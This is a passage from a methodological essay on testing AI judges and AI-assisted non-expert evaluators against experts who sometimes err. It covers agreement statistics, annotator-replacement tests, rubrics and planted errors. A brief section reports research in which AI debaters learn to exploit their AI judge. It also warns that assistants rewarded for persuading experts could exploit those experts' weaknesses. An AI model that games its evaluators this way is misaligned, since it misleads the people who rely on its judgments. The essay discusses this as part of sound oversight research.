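Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support from AI in *What Users Cannot See*. Two clinically trained raters and two AI judges assessed how far 60 responses soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation ("reframe"), or agreed with the user's own view of events and other people ("endorse"). On endorsement, the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.40, while the AI judges' kappas with the experts' average were 0.63 and 0.65. Chi and colleagues caution against concluding that the AI judges outperformed the experts.

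It is possible to estimate how well a third, equally reliable expert would do against that average. If r is the correlation between two experts and k is the number of experts in the average, then:

expected correlation with the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

The table applies this formula to the study's kappas, treating them as correlations.

| Behaviour | Two experts with each other | Third expert with their average, estimated | Qwen3.8-Max with their average | Claude Sonnet 5 with their average |
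|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On reframing, Qwen's 0.71 is above the experts' 0.69 but below the 0.75 that a third expert would probably reach. On endorsement, both AI judges score higher than a third expert probably would, but their lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true figure were 0.60, a third expert would reach 0.67 and the lead would disappear.

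The same study shows that even people without training can clear the lower bar. About three of them rated each response. On endorsement, their average had a kappa of 0.41 with the experts' average, slightly above the 0.40 between the experts. By the usual standard, they were as good as experts, yet their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had identified.

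A fair comparison holds out each rater in turn and scores them against the rest of the panel, as He and colleagues did for code summaries. They did the same for the readability of 124 pieces of code, each rated by nine computer science students. Mistral Large, an older AI judge, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, higher than the students' 0.23 with one another. But a held-out student had an alpha of 0.40 with the median of the other eight, so the AI agreed with the panel less than a student did, though the difference could be due to chance. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 0.17 to 0.19, clearly below the held-out students.

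Even this comparison slightly favours the AI, because researchers compare it with the whole panel but compare each held-out person with one fewer rater. The advantage is larger in small panels. If three experts' scores correlate at 0.40, an AI as good as each of them would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of all three, while a held-out expert would correlate at about 0.48 with the average of the other two. Researchers can remove the difference by scoring the AI against the same pairs of experts.

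Adjudicated labels are also easier to match than a single expert's. *JHealthBench-L* uses the agreement between its two physicians, a macro F1 of 0.756, as the reference line for AI graders. But the same physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels. A third physician would probably score lower than either, because the labels draw on the first two physicians' verdicts, but still above 0.756. The reference line is therefore too low for a grader scored against the adjudicated labels.

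*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the held-out comparison but sets a lenient pass mark. Three senior physicians independently judged 159 AI responses against written criteria. The researchers scored each physician against the other two and had a fourth settle their disagreements. They accepted the AI grader if its score was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. With three physicians, a grader can clear the lower quartile while scoring below two of them. The second condition is easier to meet in a small study because the interval is wider.

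### Tests with a pass mark

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a formal test of whether an AI can replace a human judge. It needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside. On each item, check whether the AI or that expert agrees better with the remaining experts.
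2. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert did at least as well as the AI. Draws count towards both shares.
3. Subtract a margin from the expert's share, because the AI is cheaper. The recommended margin is 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. The AI beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
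4. Repeat this for every expert and correct for the number of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

An AI can therefore pass while doing worse than the experts. Suppose it ties with a held-out expert on 70 of 100 pairs, does better on 12 and does worse on 18. The AI does at least as well as the expert on 82% of pairs, and the expert does at least as well as the AI on 88%. The AI still counts as beating the expert because the 6-point deficit is well inside the margin.

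Disagreement makes the test harder to pass. If the AI and the expert tie on only 30 of 100 pairs, and the AI does better on 32 and worse on 38, the measured deficit is still 6 points, but it is noisier. If the AI had the same result against each of three experts, it would fail after the correction.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, and none passed on MT-Bench with plain prompts and the full data. Zheng and colleagues had found human-level agreement on the same expert verdicts. GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out expert on 77% of the comparisons, so its failure may partly reflect noise, as there were only 120 items and each expert had judged about 82 of them. No model passed on the news summaries of *SummEval* either, though two did on smaller samples when the prompt included four examples. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

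Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical verdicts, the best possible judge under their measure always gives the majority's verdict. The test therefore shows whether an AI can stand in for a panel member, but an AI gets no credit for noticing a mistake that most of the panel missed.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people judge every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. The test repeatedly draws a few human verdicts on each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and compares agreement before and after. The AI passes if the results show with enough confidence that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

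The 10% limit is looser than it sounds. If three experts have an alpha of 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.34. One of the three pairs in that panel is still two experts, so the AI's agreement with an expert could be as low as about 0.31. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the experts share little judgment for an AI to preserve.

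*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) measured how agreement among three experts changed when each AI was counted as a fourth expert. The experts and the AIs answered questions about each of 24 research papers on whether a virus contributes to breast cancer. Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano did not significantly change overall agreement, but adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it. The Gemini models more readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for a cancer-causing microbe.

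A study of 24 papers could easily miss a modest difference between the two GPT models and experts, so the paper's conclusion that they were indistinguishable is too strong. The method also halves any difference, because when an AI joins three experts, only three of the six pairs include it. If experts agree with one another 70% of the time and with the AI 60% of the time, average agreement falls only from 70% to 65%. On multiple-choice questions, both GPT models significantly raised the group's agreement because they tended to side with the majority. An AI that always gave the most popular answer would also raise agreement, whether or not that answer was correct.

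Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, set an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. They had 54 models and three trained annotators score 1,994 answers against a reference answer. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 models passed. The researchers then compared each model's average kappa with the annotators' kappas with one another:

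z = (model's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Twenty-three models scored within one standard deviation of the human average and counted as "human-like". Another four scored above that range and counted as "super-consistent", which Han and colleagues interpret as either greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify.

The kappa stage is useful because it catches a judge that ranks answers correctly but scores them all too harshly. The categories are less convincing because three annotators form only three pairs, too few for a stable standard deviation. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, counted as human-like, while an older model with a kappa of 0.804 counted as super-consistent. The task also came with reference answers, so the average human kappa of 0.80 is much higher than is usual for open-ended work.

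### AI judges that agree with one another

In the study of cancer research papers, the AI models' answers were more alike than the experts'. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) found a much larger gap. Twelve models judged replies to hateful messages on four qualities, such as whether a reply made a specific and coherent argument. When two of the models, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, compared the coherence of replies to the same message, their kappa with each other was 0.76, but neither had a kappa above about 0.21 with the experts.

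OLMo's average kappa over all four qualities was 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. The gap was widest on whether a reply was suitable to use without editing, where OLMo's kappa reached 0.75 with another model but never exceeded 0.05 with the experts.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the reference. The experts scored replies one at a time, and the researchers converted those scores into preferences. About half of the pairs became ties because both replies had the same score. A model that rarely rates a pair as a tie would disagree with the experts on many of these pairs but could still agree with another model. The models were also older and openly available, so newer models may agree more often with experts.

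High agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine AI judges, for example, shared many of their mistakes. An AI grader's judgments should therefore not be the bar for another AI, or for a person who relies on one.

### Testing a person with AI help

The held-out comparison is easy to apply to an AI-assisted judge. Researchers can score her and each held-out expert against the same remaining experts, and the calculation is the same whether or not she had help. The other tests need some changes because one person, unlike an AI, can't judge every item.

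Suppose researchers want to know whether a kind of AI assistance works, so they give five non-experts the same AI assistant and have each judge 20 different pairs of research reports. Omar and colleagues' test suits this design because it does not require the same people to judge every pair. But it would have to resample the participants as well as the pairs. Otherwise, the test would understate the uncertainty, since one unusually good participant could be judging a fifth of the pairs.

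The margins also need a new justification. Calderon and colleagues allow an AI to do somewhat worse than a person because it is cheaper, and so do Omar and colleagues. An assisted non-expert who spends an hour on each report may cost almost as much as an expert, so a 20-point margin would be hard to defend, though a smaller one would be reasonable if experts are scarce. Han and colleagues' categories transfer least well to assisted judges, because a spread based on three pairs of annotators is weak evidence of how much assisted people differ.

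All of these tests also depend on the experts working independently of the assistant. If they consult the same AI, they may repeat its mistakes, and the assisted judge will match them more often without being more accurate. Giving the experts a different AI may not solve this, because some models agree closely with one another.

Passing a test would show that assisted non-experts can stand in for an expert on that panel, but not that the assistance helped them pass. To establish that, researchers would need to give the same test to unaided non-experts and to the AI alone. If the AI passes alone, the assisted non-experts may have just accepted its verdicts.

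## What assisted non-experts can be shown to achieve

An experiment can measure how much assistance helps even if the experts who supply the reference answers are sometimes wrong. It needs unaided non-experts, assisted non-experts and at least two experts, so that researchers can score one expert against another the same way they score the non-experts.

### One experiment worked through

Suppose non-experts pick the better of two research reports 60% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI assistant, while experts pick it 80% of the time. Assistance then adds 15 points to the non-experts' accuracy, which closes 75% of the true 20-point gap. Researchers can't observe any of these accuracies, only how often each judge matches an expert. If all mistakes are independent, the earlier formula gives a judge with accuracy q a match rate of 0.2 + 0.6q.

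| Judge | True accuracy | Score against one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided non-expert | 60% | 56% |
| Assisted non-expert | 75% | 65% |
| Another expert | 80% | 68% |

gap recovered = (65 − 56) / (68 − 56) = 9/12 = 75%

The measured figure is right because subtracting one score from another removes the 0.2, and dividing one difference by the other removes the 0.6. The researchers therefore don't need to know how accurate the experts are.

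They do need to know it if they want the gain in points. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of a disease from imperfect records. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) uses a version of the same formula that separates two kinds of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases recorded as cases, and specificity is the share of healthy people recorded as healthy. For the expert in this example, both are 80%.

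Researchers can reverse the effect by dividing the observed difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here and turns 9 points back into 15. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applied this kind of correction to a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), and the drug's lead over the placebo rose from 34 points to 41. Under a different definition of success, the correction implied that 116.5 of the 112 men on the drug had improved. This impossible result arose because the assumed sensitivity was lower than the share of men who appeared to respond. The same could happen with research reports if researchers assumed that experts were right only 70% of the time, because a judge who scored 74% would then appear to be 110% accurate.

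As in the earlier comparison of two methods, the main drawback of an imperfect reference is lower precision. The experts' lead shrinks from 20 points to 12, so researchers need about 3.2 times as many cases to measure it equally well. The smaller lead alone would require about 2.8 times as many (1/0.6²), and the rest are needed because scores close to 50% vary more from sample to sample. If each group judged its own 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the gap recovered would run from about 44% to 106%, compared with 58% to 92% for a perfect reference. With 100 pairs per group, even the interval for the experts' 12-point lead would include zero.

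Medical trials lose precision in the same way. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* calculated that a trial with 2,512 patients could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points if it recorded every outcome correctly. If it recorded outcomes with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the smallest detectable difference would be considerably larger, though still under 10 points.

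### Two ways to underestimate the help

Researchers who treat the expert's label as the truth may leave out the second expert and assume that the best possible score is 100%. On the same data, the gap recovered is then only (65 − 56) / (100 − 56), or about 20%. An assisted judge exactly as good as an expert would appear to have recovered 27% of the gap, and a perfect judge 55%, so a method that works well could look like a failure.

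The measured share of the gap recovered can also be too low if experts find some pairs much harder than others. Suppose experts are always right on half of the pairs and right 60% of the time on the other half, so they are still 80% accurate overall. Unaided non-experts are right 60% of the time on both halves. If assistance raises non-experts' accuracy to 90% on only one half, their true overall gain is 15 points whichever half it is. The measured share recovered is still 75% if they improve on the easy half, but only 15% if they improve on the hard half.

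The measure fails on hard pairs because the experts' verdicts on them are close to random, so a better judge scores little higher than a worse one. This is unfortunate, since people probably need help most with hard cases. Collecting more expert verdicts on those pairs would reduce the problem.

### Scores above expert level

Suppose a better assistant makes non-experts 90% accurate. Their score rises to 74%, and the gap recovered is 18/12, or 150%. This figure is correct, because their accuracy has risen by 30 points and the experts were only 20 points ahead of them without assistance. Readers may take it for an arithmetical error, because "gap recovered" suggests a maximum of 100%. Treating expert evaluation as an upper bound, as Bowman and colleagues do, also rules out a judge who beats the experts.

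Researchers should therefore report a figure above 100% without capping it, but they should be slow to believe it. Even with 1,000 pairs per group, a true figure of 75% could come out above 100% by chance, and a judge who shares the experts' mistakes can also score above 100%.

### How to show that a judge beats the experts

The cases where the judge and the expert disagree are the most informative. In a two-way choice without ties, exactly one of them is right when they disagree, and they are right or wrong together when they agree, so only disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. If a judge is right 90% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 26 of 100 pairs. The judge will be right on about 18 of those and the expert on about 8, which accounts for the whole 10-point difference in accuracy.

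Someone then has to settle the 26 disputes. A new expert who is right 80% of the time would side with the judge on about 16 and with the first expert on about 10. A larger experiment with roughly 270 pairs would produce about 70 disputes, enough to rule out an even split if the results came out as expected.

The new expert should not know who gave which verdict, because an earlier verdict can influence a later one. This seems to have happened when senior examiners re-marked exam papers.

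Experts may also defer to an AI. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider cases where they had disagreed with an AI judge about research reports. Near-experts, whose knowledge matched the topic less closely, accepted the AI's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to regard the differences as subjective. The AI's judgments also agreed more with those of near-experts than with those of deep experts, so a reference built from near-experts' judgments may favour people who rely on AI.

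*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over decisions, compared an AI judge, o3, with 468 online workers. The AI's agreement (alpha) with the workers' average was 0.58, while individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. When the researchers informally re-examined cases where the AI and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with the AI. This supports the AI over crowd workers who may have rushed or known little about the subject, but it is weak evidence about experts.

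Re-examining only the disputes shows whether the judge or the expert is more accurate, but it overstates the accuracy of both. In the example, the judge and the expert agree on 74 pairs and are both wrong on 2 of them. If nobody checks those 74 pairs and the disputes are settled correctly, the judge appears to be 92% accurate and the expert 82%. The difference of 10 points is right, but both figures are 2 points too high. This is why *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for assessing medical tests, advises against using this procedure to estimate a test's accuracy. Researchers can correct this by also re-examining a random sample of the cases where the judge and the expert agreed.

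A new expert who reads the same report may repeat the first expert's mistake, so new evidence is better than another opinion. In *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, researchers used antibody results, further laboratory tests, and records of hospital stays and deaths to investigate cases in which a rapid test and the laboratory test disagreed. For a research report, someone could obtain the source behind a disputed figure or redo the calculation. For code, an engineer could run the case that one reviewer expected to fail.

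Later outcomes can also settle a dispute, but they may take a lot of time to obtain. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out research ideas written by people and by AI, spending an average of about 100 hours on each idea. Other experts then reviewed the completed work. Carrying out an idea reveals problems that may not be visible in a proposal, but people still had to judge the result. Forecasts are easier to check, though few experiments can run until 2050, when it would be possible to see which report on Japan's elderly consumers was right.

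Some tasks are too broad for any one expert to judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using complementary labels, which rule out an answer without identifying the correct one. If a question has four possible answers and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random, a judge who is right 70% of the time will choose the ruled-out answer 10% of the time. Researchers can therefore calculate a judge's accuracy from how often she chooses ruled-out answers. The calculation needs a fixed list of answers, so it suits narrow questions about a report better than an overall verdict.

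### How a shared mistake rewards the wrong judge

In the earlier example of shared errors, every expert misjudges the same 10 of 100 pairs and makes about 10 further mistakes of her own. A perfect judge will therefore match an expert on about 80 pairs, while a judge who makes the 10 shared errors and no others will match on about 90.

| Judge | True accuracy | Score against one expert | True gap recovered | Measured gap recovered |
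|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided non-expert | 60% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Another expert | 80% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 80% | 200% | 92% |
| Judge misled on the same 10 pairs | 90% | 90% | 150% | 130% |

The misled judge scores 10 points higher than the perfect judge despite being less accurate, and the perfect judge appears to fall just short of expert level. A larger panel would not reverse the order. Against the majority of a very large panel, the misled judge would score 100% and the perfect judge 90%.

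A worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows how large the effect can be in medicine. The reference test catches half of the patients with the disease, and the new test catches 80%. If the two tests tend to catch the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to catch 96%.

Comparisons between two methods are often safer, because an imperfect reference may affect both in the same way. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely related to the reference's and the other's were not. This might happen when researchers compare an assistant trained on expert preferences with one that wasn't. Statistical corrections may not help, since *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with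 an imperfect reference standard* found that all the methods it tested performed poorly when the test and the reference shared errors.

Suppose researchers compare two assistants using the same 100 pairs. With either assistant, non-experts are right on 85% of the 90 ordinary pairs. The first assistant has learned from expert preferences and always leads people to the worse report in the 10 misleading pairs. The second checks claims against their sources, and its users are right on 85% of the misleading pairs too. People are more accurate with the second assistant (85% versus 76.5%) but score lower (71% versus 79.5%), so researchers who relied on the scores would choose the worse assistant.

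An assistant could plausibly learn such a mistake. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that how people perceive factual errors depends partly on how assertive an answer sounds. If this is also true of experts, an assistant trained on their choices may learn to recommend assertive reports. In the same study, AI judges with fact-checking tools agreed with the known correct verdicts on long factual answers more often than human annotators did, so an assistant that looks things up may avoid some of the mistakes people make.

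Training an assistant to win a judge's approval could make the problem worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training AI debaters with a weaker AI as the judge, and suggests that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in the experiments, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. The experiments did not use human experts as judges, but an assistant rewarded for persuading experts would have a similar incentive to exploit their weaknesses.

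Researchers can reduce the risk by taking the reference from experts whose preferences were not used to train the assistant. This removes the influence of those particular experts' habits, but not of mistakes common to the whole profession. To look for such mistakes, researchers can collect cases where new evidence has shown the experts to be wrong and check whether assisted people repeat the experts' mistake more often than unaided people.

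### Experiments that scored assisted people

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 scored assisted people against experts on open-ended work. The closest is a randomised trial of AI-assisted cardiologists, in which the participants produced the work instead of judging it.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. General cardiologists would normally refer such patients to a subspecialist. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. One of three subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which.

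The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones.

The difference in missing content is the strongest result (P = 0.0021). The overall preference is less certain than the paper suggests. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a P value of 0.02 from a test that treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of cases. But each case produced a single verdict, so the percentages depend on each other. The assisted assessments won 50 cases and lost 35, and a sign test, which compares those wins and losses, gives a P value of about 0.13.

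The trial can't show how much of the gap to expert level the assistance closed, because no subspecialist assessed the patients from scratch. It also can't show how often two subspecialists would have agreed, because only one compared each pair. The evaluators may have shared preferences with other specialists at the same centre, who had given feedback on AMIE's answers to nine other cases. O’Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge this possible institutional bias, and that expert preference can't establish a benefit to patients.

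In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), assisted people judged AI-written work, but only one sentence at a time. Online workers rated whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the study compared their ratings with the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking. Across all 1,918 sentences, unaided workers agreed with that majority verdict 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker agreed with it 87.7% of the time.

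The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance on sentences for which the AI had low confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, unaided workers scored 67.3%. Workers who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped workers when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Workers who saw two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, scored 64.9%, not significantly different from unaided workers.

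Search results and quotations recovered about 18% of the gap on those 280 sentences, if the top of the gap is set at 100% agreement with the fact-checkers' majority. The real figure may be higher, because another trained fact-checker would probably not match the majority every time. If that fact-checker matched it on 85% of these sentences, the share recovered would be 34%. Scoring a fourth fact-checker on the same sentences would settle where the top should be.

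In a later round, after workers had more practice, search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and unaided workers scored 82.7% on the full set. Any figure for the gap recovered therefore applies to a particular group of people at a particular stage of learning. Jain and colleagues expect this kind of research to become harder as AI improves, because experts will be less able to supply a trustworthy reference.

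Most other recent oversight experiments use questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. Reading a debate between two AI models raised one group's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser left the other group's accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But the debate group started lower, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The dataset determined which statement was true, so the result doesn't depend on expert agreement, but it also doesn't show whether debate would help people compare two sound reports.

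These experiments also show why researchers need to know how the AI scores alone. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with an AI's help. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's original answer every time would have given 75%. In the second, 106 people spent up to about 20 minutes researching each of the AI's answers online. Those who also received AI-written research guidelines were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, both slightly below the AI's 75%.

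Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues, whose assisted participants had outperformed both the AI and unaided people. On exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Some may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the AI alone, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise when the AI is wrong.

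### What each kind of reference supports

In laboratory medicine, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when no true standard is available. Researchers who score assisted non-experts against an expert could likewise report agreement with that expert, and use "accuracy" only when they have evidence of which verdicts are correct.

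| Reference | What a good result for assisted people supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's verdicts | They agree with this expert more often than unaided people do | How another expert would score, and whether the judges became more accurate |
| Two or more independent experts | An estimate of the gap recovered, if mistakes are unrelated and experts are about equally reliable on every case | Whether the judges share the experts' mistakes |
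| Blind preference between assisted and unaided work | Experts of this kind prefer the assisted work | Whether the work is good enough to use, or as good as an expert's |
| Blind re-examination of disputed cases | The judges are more accurate than the experts, if the re-examiner does not share either side's mistakes | How accurate either group is, unless someone also checks agreed cases |
| New evidence or later outcomes | The judges were right where the experts were wrong, on points that the evidence settles | Which of two sound pieces of work is better |
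| An answer key | The judges are more accurate on these questions | Whether the improvement carries over to open-ended work |

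## Rubrics and planted errors as substitutes for an overall verdict

Researchers can ask narrower questions about each report, usually in the form of a rubric, instead of asking experts which of two reports is better. They can also put a flaw into a report and see whether a judge finds it.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a piece of work either meets or doesn't meet. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions with 10 to 30 criteria each. One question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without having to sell other assets. An answer earns 10 points for giving the correct formula for the liquidity ratio and 7 for recommending borrowing arranged in advance. Some criteria have negative weights, so an answer can lose points for discussing an irrelevant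 section of the tax code.

score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and a penalty of 4. An answer that meets the first two and incurs the penalty scores (10 + 7 − 4) / 20, or 65%.

Akyürek and colleagues told the professionals to write criteria that each test one thing, don't overlap, and are worded so that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets them. High agreement on criteria therefore comes partly from choosing questions that people can agree on.

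### Whether experts agree more on criteria

Recent benchmarks report very different levels of agreement. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked three people with the relevant professional background to check AI-written reports on chemistry, physics, finance and consulting against a list of criteria. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors scored students' research proposals on 36 criteria.

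| Study | What the experts judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | AI-written professional reports | Fleiss's kappa | 0.91 |
| *DRBench Pro* | AI-written research reports | Cohen's kappa | 0.84 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | AI answers on law and finance | Cohen's kappa | 0.59 |
| *Exposía* | Students' research proposals | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 |

Most of the kappas for overall preferences between summaries or reports were between 0.4 and 0.6. Agreement on criteria was much higher in Wang and colleagues' study and *DRBench Pro*, at the top of that range in Akyürek and colleagues' study, and well below it in *Exposía*.

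The type of criterion probably explains much of the difference in agreement. One of Wang and colleagues' criteria requires a report to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, and a reader can check this by looking for the statement. The instructors in *Exposía* agreed least about content, such as a proposal's motivation and methodology, and a score for methodology is close to an overall verdict on part of the work. Physicians applying set criteria still disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

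These figures can't be compared closely. Kappa rises when a report plainly meets some criteria and plainly misses others, as it does when researchers add bad reports to a set. The low alpha in *Exposía* may be partly due to little variation in the scores, since the instructors' weighted raw agreement averaged 79%. The studies in the table also don't report how often the same experts agreed on an overall verdict. The two engineers who judged coding agents for Heiner and colleagues agreed more often on which attempt was better than on the criteria, but they compared only 15 pairs.

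Narrow criteria also help AI graders agree with experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a grader that answered yes-or-no questions about AI health advice had an intraclass correlation of 0.88 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.29 for a grader that applied general principles. This shows that an AI can apply criteria much as experts do, but not that two experts would choose the same criteria.

### Disagreement about what to reward

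The main objection to rubrics is that they can move disagreement into the choice and weighting of the criteria. Suppose two specialists check the two reports on Japan's elderly consumers against five criteria and agree on every answer. One has a government planner in mind and the other a retailer, so they weight the criteria differently.

| Criterion | First report | Second report | Planner's weight | Retailer's weight |
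|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates total demand in 2050 | Met | Not met | 8 | 3 |
| Tests the forecast's assumptions | Met | Not met | 4 | 3 |
| Describes separate customer groups | Not met | Met | 3 | 7 |
| Lists what each group may buy | Not met | Met | 3 | 5 |
| Gives sources for population figures | Met | Met | 2 | 2 |
| **Score with the planner's weights** | **70%** | **40%** | | |
| **Score with the retailer's weights** | **40%** | **70%** | | |

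The specialists agree perfectly on which criteria each report meets (kappa = 1), yet they rank the reports in opposite order. Equal weights would give both reports 60%, but that tie would depend on how the rubric is divided into criteria. If it had separate criteria for describing active retirees and older adults living alone, the second report would win by 67% to 50%.

In a similar case from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that explained both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours lost to a less informative answer whose single recommendation met three overlapping criteria.

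If one report meets every positive criterion the other meets and at least one more, and neither incurs a penalty, changing the weights can't reverse their order. But competent reports often have different strengths, and then the order can depend on the weights.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much this matters in practice. For each of 823 clinical cases, two clinicians independently wrote weighted rubrics for AI-written notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if an AI scorer using it consistently rated the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. The same scorer then used both rubrics to rank ten AI-written notes.

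In the later experiments, the two rubrics' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rubrics agreed on 70% of pairs, about as often as experts agree when they simply choose the better report. The scorer gave almost the same scores when it repeated the grading, so its inconsistency can't explain much of the disagreement. However, the median note in these experiments scored about 95%, which left little difference in quality to detect. Shah and colleagues consider this part of the explanation, so two clinicians' rubrics might agree more often on notes that vary more in quality.

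Experts can disagree widely on scores as well as rankings. When the business experts in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* used their own rubrics to score the same ten answers, only 46.7% of score pairs were within ten percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Each expert used only their own rubric, so some of the gap may come from how strictly they applied it.

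*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that rubrics by the same author can give the same work different scores. One AI model wrote three rubrics for each coding task, and scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with a single rubric.

One argument for rubrics is that experts usually accept criteria written by others. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria in Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark as accurate and relevant. But accepting a criterion is easier than thinking of it, and the same is true of defects in code review, where reviewers list different ones. The endorsement also doesn't show that the experts would have given each criterion the same weight.

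### How planted errors provide a known answer

Planting an error avoids the need for expert agreement because the researchers know what is wrong with the work. They might change a figure in the first report on Japan so that total demand no longer equals the sum of its parts, then ask people to review the report. If unaided non-experts find 30 of 100 such errors, assisted non-experts find 50, and experts find 70, then assistance has closed half the gap between non-experts and experts. A reviewer also gets credit for finding a planted error that every expert missed.

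In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI used planted errors to test AI critiques of summaries. They had first tried asking people to compare answers, but found that harder to work with. Instead, they had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Reviewers then listed as many problems as they could find, either alone or with eight AI-written critiques to help. The writer of each summary checked whether the reviewers had found the flaw.

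Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% of the time without them, each with a standard error of about 5 points. Reviewers who saw AI critiques also reported more problems in ordinary summaries, but some of those could have been convincing false alarms, so the hidden flaws were a useful check. The authors judged a similar share of the reported problems valid in both groups, 71% with AI critiques and 73% without.

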